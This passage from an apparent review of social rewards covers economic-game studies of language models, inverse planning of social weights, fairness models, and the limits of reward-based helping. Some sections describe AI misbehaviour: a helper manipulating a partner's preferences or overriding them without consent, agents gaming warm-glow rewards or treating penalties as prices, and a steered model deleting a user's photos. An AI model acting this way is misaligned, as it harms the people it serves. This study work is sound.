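| Above 2.6 | 61° | 1.83 | Altruistic |

(Weights in the gaps give intermediate angles, because the items use rounded numbers.) An angle of 37° therefore fits both a weight of 0.6, which is too low for an agent to cooperate with a cooperator in our prisoner's dilemma, and a weight of 0.9, which is high enough. It also fits someone who only wants equal outcomes, though the slider has nine further items that help separate this motive from altruism. The scale is worst at measuring spite. An agent with $w = -1$ should have an angle of −45° but scores −16°, and a more spiteful agent would score no lower.

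Real people often choose options in the middle of a list, which gives a wider range of angles. Even so, the most common scores in the human sample that Saponara and colleagues use were 35°, 37° and 8°, and two of these appear in the table.

### Inferring weights from recordings

Outside an experiment, nobody arranges the payoffs to make motives visible. Villin and Dimitrakakis try to infer both private rewards and social weights from recordings of agents acting together, whereas the robots in a Social MDP infer them during the interaction. For a group of $n$ agents, the model is

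$$u_i = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{w_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

The weight applies to the others' average reward. The model's altruism scale marks −1, 0 and 1, but the main experiments use weights from −5 to 5.

The model assumes that agents act almost optimally and know one another's private rewards. An agent's private reward, such as enjoyment of carrying boxes, depends only on its own action and the state. Each agent is also assumed to put the same weight on everyone else's reward, which is restrictive because people are often kind to friends and hostile to rivals. The method learns by comparing how an agent behaves with different partners, so it could mistake such favouritism for a different private reward. Levine's players, whose weights depend on the other person's character, would also break this assumption.

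Recordings of a single group are not enough to recover the private rewards, even if the observer already knows every weight. For example, we could add a bonus for entering a state and an equivalent penalty for leaving it, and the agents would behave exactly as before. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees each of $n+1$ agents in two different groups can recover the weights exactly and the private rewards up to a constant. Changing partners helps because if we guess an agent's weight wrongly, we have to adjust its private reward to explain what it does with one partner, and the adjusted reward then fails to explain what it does with another. The proof requires the new partners to sufficiently change the consequences of the agent's actions, which is hard to check in practice. It also assumes that the observer knows the agents' exact policies and how consistently they choose.

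The algorithm has to work with less information than this:

1. For each group, it draws a sample of policies that could have produced the recorded actions.
2. It proposes private rewards and weights for all the agents, and compares each sampled policy with the softmax policy that an agent with those rewards would use against the same partners. The closer the match, the more probable the proposal.

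The probability of a proposal, given a policy $\pi$, is proportional to

$$P(r,w)\,e^{-c\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \max_i \sum_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $P(r,w)$ is the prior probability of the proposal, $\sigma_i$ is the softmax policy, $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $c$ sets how strictly the algorithm penalises a mismatch. The algorithm averages over possible values of $\beta$ and improves its proposals in small steps with random noise. It doesn't have to solve the whole game for an equilibrium, which saves a lot of computation.

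Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the algorithm on randomly generated games with three players and 512 states, and on a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef wants to deliver meals, another to cook them and the third to do both. All three are selfish or slightly spiteful, with weights between −0.25 and 0. The table gives the squared errors, scaled so that random guessing would score 1. Both columns use the same total number of recordings.

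| What the algorithm estimated | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, random games | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Weights, kitchen | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Private rewards, kitchen | 0.016 | 0.225 |

Seeing agents with different partners clearly helps. A slower method that assumes the agents are exactly in equilibrium also did well in the random games, with an error of 0.059 from one group. That assumption was correct for the simulated agents, but it might not be for people.

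The errors are less impressive when expressed in the same units as the weight. If random guessing means picking a number between −5 and 5, the typical error is about 0.6 in the random games and 0.26 in the kitchen. The kitchen error would then be as large as the whole range of the chefs' true weights, so the method couldn't reliably tell a slightly spiteful chef from a selfish one.

The estimates of private rewards were more useful. Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner that put a chosen weight on the remaining chef's estimated reward. A higher weight reliably made the remaining chef better off when the estimates came from several groups. With estimates from an earlier method, it didn't reliably help and sometimes made the chef worse off.

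### Language models as dictators and proposers

Researchers have given the same economic games to language models, usually with imaginary money. The answers vary widely between models and between wordings of the same question.

Einwiller and colleagues asked eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to divide \$10 with another participant, using ten neutral wordings and repeating each ten times. Most models typically split the money equally. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave most of it away, while a small Qwen model was more inclined to keep it. Gemini was far more generous when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question, also mattered. Replacing a one-line prompt with the longer one used by DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous. The Claude and DeepSeek models stayed close to an equal split.

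The role a model plays can matter even more. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten open-weight models. Mistral Small 3.2 suggested giving about 6 per cent when it advised the dictator, gave about 29 per cent when the prompt addressed it as the dictator, and gave about 51 per cent when the prompt described two players and then asked it to be one of them. Gemma 3 gave nothing in any version.

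Cook and colleagues also estimated inequity aversion and concluded that it was stronger in most of the models than in people. Their estimates have the same problem as the box example. The formula has three unknowns (the dislike of being ahead, the dislike of being behind and the noise in the choices), but only two quantities can be measured from the offers, which are the rates at which they become rarer below and above an equal split. For OLMo 2, the estimates are about 3.7 for being ahead and 1.1 for being behind, but values of 2.1 and 0.3 with half the noise would predict the same offers. The data show that the dislike of being ahead is above 1/2 in most of the models, which is higher than the human average of about 0.42 that Cook and colleagues cite, but not how far above 1/2 it is or whether the models dislike being behind more than people do.

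In the ultimatum game, an offer may reflect fear of rejection as well as generosity. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide sums from \$10 to \$10,000. The models played for themselves or advised a person, and the opponent was either a human or another AI. Average offers ranged from 7.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for the small Llama 3.2. At \$10, the larger Llama 3.3 offered practically everything when it played for itself against another AI, but only about a quarter when it advised a person playing against another person, so no single social weight could describe its behaviour in both cases.

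### Stated and enacted preferences

The slider gives similarly unstable results. Saponara and colleagues gave it to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and two versions of Qwen 3.5, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Their average angles ranged from about 8° to 37°, so none was competitive on average. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier work, also reports mostly prosocial scores. But GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Listing the options in reverse order tended to lower the scores.

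The models' scores also did not predict how they played the centipede game, in which players take or pass a growing pot. But when Saponara and colleagues gave the models real people's slider choices and told them to act accordingly, more prosocial profiles generally led to more passing, so the models could work out what someone with a given orientation would do.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared stated and enacted preferences. They gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 fifteen sets of one-off choices, including slider-type allocations, and three social dilemmas lasting up to five rounds. A scripted partner followed a rule stated in the prompt, so the models didn't have to guess what it would do.

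In the one-off choices, all three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own ($w \approx 1$), but in the dilemmas the estimated weight was close to 0. A model might contribute little because it plans badly, so Abels and colleagues also estimated how far ahead each model looked, how much it discounted the future and how often it chose at random. They acknowledge that these estimates may not uniquely separate preferences from mistakes. But even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their stated preferences predicted.

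The models' preferences in one dilemma did help predict their choices in the others. Instructions also had a strong effect. The estimated share of concern for the partner averaged 0.05 in the dilemmas when the prompt told the models to care only about their own payoff, and 0.93 when it told them to care only about the partner's. A developer would therefore learn more about how a model will treat others by watching it play a similar game, under the instructions it will have in use, than by giving it a questionnaire.

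### Are language models spiteful?

There is much less evidence on spite. The altruism estimate of Abels and colleagues runs from 0 to 1, so a spiteful model could score 0 and look selfish. Their formula can represent a preference for a gap between the players' payoffs, but the models showed little sign of this preference without special instructions.

Rejected offers in the ultimatum game are a better place to look for spite, because the responder gives up money to make the proposer lose more. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found less envy and more guilt in language models than in people. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Gemma model accepted any positive offer, although its guilt parameter was about 0.54. Neither result suggests spite, but a model that accepts every positive offer may just be following the game's well-known textbook solution.

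*The Pain Axis* (2026) comes closest to testing pointless harm. When Qwen 2.5 32B had the option of doing nothing, it never chose to delete a user's photos or another model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. After the researchers altered its internal activity along a direction associated with pain, it chose to delete the photos 75 per cent of the time and the other model's weights 58 per cent of the time. This wasn't clearly spite, because the altered model also chose to delete its own weights 75 per cent of the time.

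The slider item that fixes one's own points at 85 would make a cleaner test than the overall angle, which mixes this choice with five others. Saponara and colleagues report only the angle. A model that repeatedly left the other person with 15 points, whatever the wording or order of the options, would be lowering someone else's payoff for no gain. An experimenter could then deduct a point or two from the model each time it did this, and raise the deduction until it stopped, to measure how negative a weight it puts on the other person's payoff.

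## What do these rewards leave out of real social interaction?

The tests in the previous section measure only the value one agent puts on another's payoff. But people also care why someone acted, keep promises to people they dislike, and resent help they didn't ask for. A designer can imitate much of this with extra reward terms, or with weights that change with the circumstances. This works fairly well for intentions but badly for consent, because an agent can trade a reward term against other rewards, while consent is supposed to settle whether the agent may act at all.

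### The same offer with different alternatives

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) compared four small ultimatum games. In each, the proposer could either offer to keep 8 points and give the responder 2, or make one other offer, which differed between games. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* (Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad, 2005) reanalysed the choices of the 45 responders and estimated how much they felt entitled to in each game.

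| Proposer's alternative (proposer, responder) | Responders who rejected 8 and 2 | Estimated entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 20 of 45 | 2.5 |
| 2, 8 | 12 of 45 | 1.9 |
| None | 8 of 45 | 1.6 |
| 10, 0 | 4 of 45 | 1.3 |

A responder rejects 2 points out of 10 only if their weight is below −1/4, so a responder with a fixed weight should either reject the offer in all four games or accept it in all four. Inequity aversion predicts the same, with the cut-off at $\alpha = 1/3$. Neither can explain why five times as many people rejected the offer when the proposer could have offered an equal split as when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything.

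Intentions don't explain all the rejections, since eight people refused even when the proposer had no choice. Fehr and Schmidt describe a further experiment in which a rejection took 2 points from each player, so the gap between them stayed the same. The rejection rate for the same offer was 19 per cent, compared with 56 per cent under the usual rules. Some people evidently wanted to punish the proposer even when this didn't make the outcome more equal, but many more refused when refusing also removed the gap.

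### Rabin's model of kindness

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, put beliefs about intentions into the payoff itself. Agent $i$'s kindness to agent $j$ is

$$k_{ij}=\frac{r_j-r_j^{\text{fair}}}{r_j^{\max}-r_j^{\min}}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward that agent $i$ believes it is giving agent $j$, and $r_j^{\max}$ and $r_j^{\min}$ are the most and the least it could have given. The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least, not counting wasteful outcomes that make one agent worse off and the other no better off. Agent $i$ then maximises

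$$u_i=r_i+\tilde k_{ji}\,(1+k_{ij})$$

where $\tilde k_{ji}$ is how kind it believes agent $j$ is being in return. If that number is positive, agent $i$ gains by being kind, and if it is negative, agent $i$ gains by being unkind.

Suppose we multiply all the payoffs in our prisoner's dilemma by $X$. If each agent expects the other to cooperate, each can give the other either $3X$ or nothing, so cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting a kindness of −1/2. Cooperating is then worth $3X+0.75$ and defecting $5X+0.25$, so both cooperate when $X$ is below 1/4. If each expects the other to defect, both feel badly treated, because the other could have given them $5X$ and chose to give them $X$. Both then defect, whatever the value of $X$.

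Inequity aversion can also make both outcomes stable, but it differs from Rabin's model when one player is forced to cooperate. An inequity-averse partner might still cooperate. In Rabin's model, forced cooperation has a kindness of zero, so the partner feels no gratitude and defects. The experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review gave conflicting results. In one, two-thirds of second movers responded kindly when the first mover chose to be kind, but only one-third did when the first mover had been forced to make the same choice. In another, forced kindness was rewarded at least as much as voluntary kindness. The evidence that people punish bad intentions is much more consistent than the evidence that they reward good ones. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* disputes that punishing bad intentions and rewarding good ones belong to a single preference for fairness.

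Rabin's most damaging example for social rewards involves two people who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers opera and the other prefers boxing. Suppose the boxing fan goes to the boxing. If the opera fan thinks the boxing fan expected company there, the opera fan will want to go too. If the opera fan thinks the boxing fan expected them to be at the opera, the boxing fan's choice looks spiteful. When the stakes are small, the opera fan will then prefer to sit through the opera alone, to hurt the boxing fan in return. The boxing fan's action and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so no social reward calculated from payoffs alone, however complicated, could make the opera fan strictly prefer boxing in one case and opera in the other.

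The model has serious faults of its own. It adds money to kindness, which has no units, so its predictions depend on the currency. Two people who would get 60 cents each for mutual cooperation have an $X$ of 0.2 if we count in dollars and 20 if we count in cents, and under the model they can cooperate only in the first case. It also has too many equilibria, including some in which ultimatum game proposers offer more than half, which almost never happens in experiments.

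### Letting the weight depend on beliefs

A simpler reply keeps the basic formula but lets $w$ vary. In a version by Segal and Sobel, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, the weight depends on what an agent expects the other to do. In our prisoner's dilemma, an agent could have a weight above 2/3 on a partner it expects to cooperate and below 1/4 on one it expects to defect. It would then cooperate with the first and defect against the second, which no fixed weight can produce. Varying the weight in this way still can't reproduce the example of the evening out, because the opera fan expects the same action in both cases.

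In Cox and colleagues' model, an agent gives more weight to the other player's payoff the more that player has done for it, compared with what it felt entitled to. The model matches the acceptance rates in the four small games almost exactly, but this is weak evidence because it has eight adjustable numbers and only eight rates to match. Cox and colleagues also estimate each entitlement from the same rejections the model is meant to explain.

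Levine's weight, which depends on the other player's character, may need fewer assumptions here. If proposers ignore the risk of rejection, one who keeps 8 points when an equal split is available must have a weight below 1 on the responder. So must one who keeps 8 points when the alternative is to give 8 away, but this is weaker evidence of character, because 33 of the 45 proposers made that choice and only 14 passed up the equal split. A proposer with no alternative reveals nothing, and one who gives 2 points when they could have kept all 10 must have a weight above 1. If responders are more hostile to proposers who seem less altruistic, this gives the same order as the table. The proposers had reason to fear rejection, though. Forty of the 45 responders turned down an offer of nothing, so even a selfish proposer would have offered them 2.

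An agent that infers others' weights by inverse planning already does most of what is needed to account for intentions, because it judges each action against the alternatives. It would only have to make its own weight depend on the weights it infers, as the extended Social MDP does with its five interactions. Of the objections in this section, the one about intentions seems to require only a better formula, and researchers already have several.

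### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, distinguishes two reasons for helping, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's example of someone who learns that other people are being tortured. If the knowledge makes this person sick, the concern is sympathy. If they feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are prepared to act against it, it is commitment. Sympathy is in a sense self-interested, because stopping the torture also relieves the helper's distress. Commitment can require people to do something that leaves them worse off, even counting any satisfaction they get from it.

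A social reward that measures an agent's welfare can express sympathy but not commitment. However, a social reward doesn't have to measure welfare. A planner maximises a number, and a designer can subtract 100 points for telling a lie without supposing that lies distress the planner. This is enough to produce principled behaviour, but a guarantee about social rewards is then not necessarily a guarantee about welfare. Ray and Vohra's theorem, for example, guarantees that no other outcome would give one agent a higher social reward without lowering another's. If those rewards include commitments, the outcome might still leave everybody worse off than they could be.

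The two motives can also lead to different actions. Someone who acts only to relieve their own distress could turn off the news instead of helping. Similarly, a learning agent that loses reward only when it *sees* another agent get hurt can avoid the loss by either preventing the injury or looking away. Including the other agent's actual reward in the social term removes the incentive to look away, but most agents outside a simulation have only their observations to go on.

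### Warm glow

The economist James Andreoni proposed around 1990 that donors get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, in addition to any concern for the people who benefit. The previous section's private reward for carrying a partner's box works the same way. We can distinguish a warm glow from altruism by letting a third agent carry the box. Carrying takes 1 point of effort and gives the partner 4 points. An altruist with $w=1/2$ gets a social reward of 1 if it carries the box and 2 if the third agent does, so it prefers that the third agent carry it. An agent with $w=0$ and a warm glow worth 2 points gets 1 if it carries the box and nothing if another agent does.

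Andreoni used the idea that donors value the act of giving to explain why public spending doesn't fully displace private gifts. If the government taxes a pure altruist by \$10 and gives the money to their favourite charity, the altruist should give \$10 less. A donor who values the act of giving will cut back by less.

Warm glow is easy to encode because it rewards the act of helping, but this also makes it risky. An agent that earns 2 points for each box it carries has a reason to unload the boxes and carry them again, and one rewarded for rescues has a reason to let people get into trouble. Instead, giving the partner's own reward a positive weight in the agent's reward avoids this, provided the partner loses more from the trouble than it gains from the rescue.

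### What if everyone did that?

Alger and Weibull's 2013 work on what they call *Homo moralis* comes closer to acting on principle. In a game where both players have the same choices and payoffs, let $r(x,y)$ be an agent's environment reward when it does $x$ and the other does $y$. The agent maximises

$$u_i=(1-\kappa)\,r(x,y)+\kappa\,r(x,x)$$

The second term is the payoff the agent would get if the other agent acted the same way. At $\kappa=0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\kappa=1$ it chooses the action that would give it the highest payoff if both agents took it. Alger and Weibull show that evolution can favour such preferences when similar individuals tend to meet each other and can't see each other's preferences.

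In our prisoner's dilemma, a Kantian agent facing a defector gets $3\kappa$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates once $\kappa$ exceeds 1/3. Facing a cooperator, it cooperates once $\kappa$ exceeds 1/2. It resembles an altruist in this game, although its formula doesn't include the other agent's reward. The two behave differently in the Stag Hunt. Suppose hunting together gives each player 2 points, gathering mushrooms gives 1, and a lone hunter loses 2. If the partner is certain to gather, an agent that hunts scores 3 points less than it would by gathering and helps nobody, so no altruist would hunt, however much weight it gave the partner's reward. A Kantian agent gets $-2+4\kappa$ by hunting and 1 by gathering, so it hunts alone when $\kappa$ exceeds 3/4.

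A social weight can't produce this, whether it is admirable or merely stubborn. The formula also shares an old problem with Kant's test, because its answer depends on how the action is described. In Clean Up, if every agent cleaned the river all the time, none would eat, and if every agent only ate, the apples would run out. An agent gets a sensible answer only if it imagines everyone adopting a rule such as cleaning for part of the day. Alger and Weibull deal with unequal roles by having agents choose a rule for every role they might occupy, but a designer would still have to decide which roles and rules to include.

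### Whose points are worth more?

A reward doesn't have to match how well an agent or person is doing. A learning agent's reward is a number someone chose to shape its behaviour, while in inverse planning, an observer infers a person's reward to explain their choices. A large reward for cigarettes may best explain a smoker's choices, and a helper that acted on that inference would keep supplying cigarettes.

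Even when choices are a good guide to welfare, they don't reveal its scale, because an observer can't separate the size of someone's rewards from how consistently they choose. A robot with one glass of water for two thirsty people can therefore learn from their choices that each wants it, but not who needs it more. Scaling both people's rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives an answer, but only by assuming that each person's best outcome matters equally.

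Nash welfare avoids part of this problem. With two people, it ranks outcomes by the product of their rewards, so multiplying one person's rewards by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking depends on where zero is. Suppose one outcome gives the two people 1 and 9 points, and another gives them 4 each. The products are 9 and 16, so the second outcome ranks higher. If we add 10 to the first person's reward in both outcomes, that person's choices stay the same, but the products become 99 and 56, and the first outcome ranks higher. Someone therefore has to decide what level of reward counts as zero for each person, and can't work it out from how people behave.

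### Changing minds and overriding choices

Suppose a helper's partner wants a pear that is hard to reach, while apples are plentiful. The helper could fetch the pear or persuade its partner to like apples. If the social reward depends on what the partner wants at the time, persuasion may be the easier way to earn it. If the reward depends only on what the partner wanted at the start, the helper gains nothing from persuasion, but it will keep delivering pears after the partner has tired of them. It may even try to stop the partner from discovering apples.

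We could count only changes of mind that the partner would have approved beforehand. This rules out most manipulation, but also much education, since people often can't appreciate music or mathematics until they have learned some. Social MDPs avoid the problem by assuming that agents can't change one another's goals, but that assumption doesn't hold for a helper that can talk.

A helper can also satisfy someone's goal while taking the decision away from them. If a person is walking slowly towards a tree, a strong robot with a large positive weight might pick them up and put them down beside it. The person's reward for reaching the tree rises, but the basic formula doesn't account for the fact that they never agreed to be carried. Interfering with people for their own good, against their will, is paternalism. A designer who thinks it is wrong could penalise the robot for acting without consent,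 but a more altruistic robot would still interfere more readily because it gives more weight to the expected benefit. If the penalty is 10 points, a robot with $w=2$ will override anyone it expects to benefit by more than 5.

Rewarding the helper for keeping people's options open, as empowerment does, makes this less likely, but it still treats a person's control as one quantity among others. Removing forbidden actions from the robot's choices altogether, however large their benefit, is more faithful to the idea of consent. The robot might then press people until they agree, so the rule would also have to exclude consent obtained by threats or deception. An absolute rule is also sometimes too strict. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a bystander may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river.

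Mill's case depends on the person being mistaken about whether the bridge is safe. In a Social MDP every agent can see the whole world, so an observer would have to interpret the step onto the bridge as a random slip or a wish to fall in. A helper can tell a mistake from a choice it disagrees with only if it models what people believe as well as what they want. Even then, it would need some reason to respect the choice.

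### Promises, norms and roles

An earlier section left a red robot holding a log that it had received from a yellow one, with no selfish reason to deliver the axe it owed. Charness and Dufwenberg's model of guilt, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, supplies one. In the notation used here, a simple version is

$$u_i=r_i-g\,\max(m_j-r_j,\,0)$$

where $m_j$ is the reward that agent $i$ believes agent $j$ is expecting, and $g$ is the strength of the guilt. (This is guilt about letting someone down, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents felt it about being ahead.) Bringing the axe costs the red robot 3 points. If the yellow robot is expecting the 8 points the axe would give it, breaking the agreement costs the red robot $8g$ in guilt. It therefore delivers when $g$ exceeds 3/8. An altruist needs a weight of the same size, but would also bring the axe to a robot that expected nothing.

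In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiments, people who had promised to return a favour were more likely to do so, and their partners were more likely to trust them. The researchers' formula attributes this to the expectations that a promise creates. It therefore implies that a promise doesn't bind if the other person never believed it, and that a stranger who expects a present for no reason is owed one. Most people would disagree with both implications. A penalty for breaking promises would handle these cases better, though the agent would need a record of its promises and a way to recognise when it had been released from them.

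Norms seem even easier to encode, as a penalty for each violation, but people can treat a penalty as a charge for something they are allowed to do. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) describes Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently taken the fine as payment for a service. An agent that only maximises reward treats every penalty this way. It will break the rule whenever that gains it more reward than the penalty takes away, and it has no reason to care whether others regard the act as wrong unless a designer adds that to its reward too.

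Roles change what counts as help. A teacher who gives every pupil full marks raises the pupils' rewards, and a referee who favours the weaker team raises that team's rewards, but neither is doing the job. A designer could make the weight an agent gives to others' rewards depend on their roles. Cox and colleagues include a term for status, so that a proposer who earned the position by doing well in a quiz can count for more than one who got it by chance. This allows an agent to treat people differently according to their positions, but it doesn't specify what those positions require. A referee's role, for example, mostly requires giving no weight to who gains.

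Third parties are the simplest case, because the basic formula can include them by adding another weight. A designer can set that weight to give them more consideration than people often do. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which groups of five divided a sum by majority vote, and 65 per cent of proposals left two members with nothing. In another, a proposer could divide 3,000 points among three people or a smaller sum between two, and 90 per cent of proposers left the third person out when the smaller sum was 2,500 or 2,800. A model that reproduced human behaviour would often ignore third parties, so a designer who wants to protect them has to choose the weights on other grounds.

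### Do infants prefer helpers?

The experiments with Social MDPs showed that adults readily describe moving shapes as helping or hindering. Researchers have often gone further and treated helping as a basic category of human thought, present before language. Much of the support came from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom. Infants watched a wooden climber try and fail to get up a hill. One character pushed it up from below and another pushed it back down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer.

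The same paper proposed a less social explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) replied with experiments that tested the bouncing against social cues, and concluded that infants' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. If so, infants prefer the helper only when they can tell what the climber is trying to do, as a goal-based account would predict.

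Later attempts to replicate the result have mostly failed. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, even though Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. About 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, about 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. A sample this large would have clearly shown a preference close to the original 26 out of 28.

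Infants' preference for helpers may still exist in a weaker form, or develop later. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found that 11-month-olds looked longer at a character that had helped someone with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene. But the infants struggled with characters that behaved inconsistently, so they may not form a stable view of who is helpful.

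These results undermine the claim that a preference for helpers appears reliably by six months. They are weaker evidence about whether infants can recognise helping, because an infant could understand what both characters were doing and have no preference about which one to hold. They also don't affect the evidence from adults. Even if children have to learn what helping is, adults could apply the category without effort, and it could be a useful building block in a planner. A more direct test of recognition would be to show infants a character that helps by pushing, then one that helps by opening a door or stepping aside, and check whether they treat these as the same kind of act. We would expect them to if they understand helping as a social weight on another's reward, since the movements have in common only whose goal they serve.
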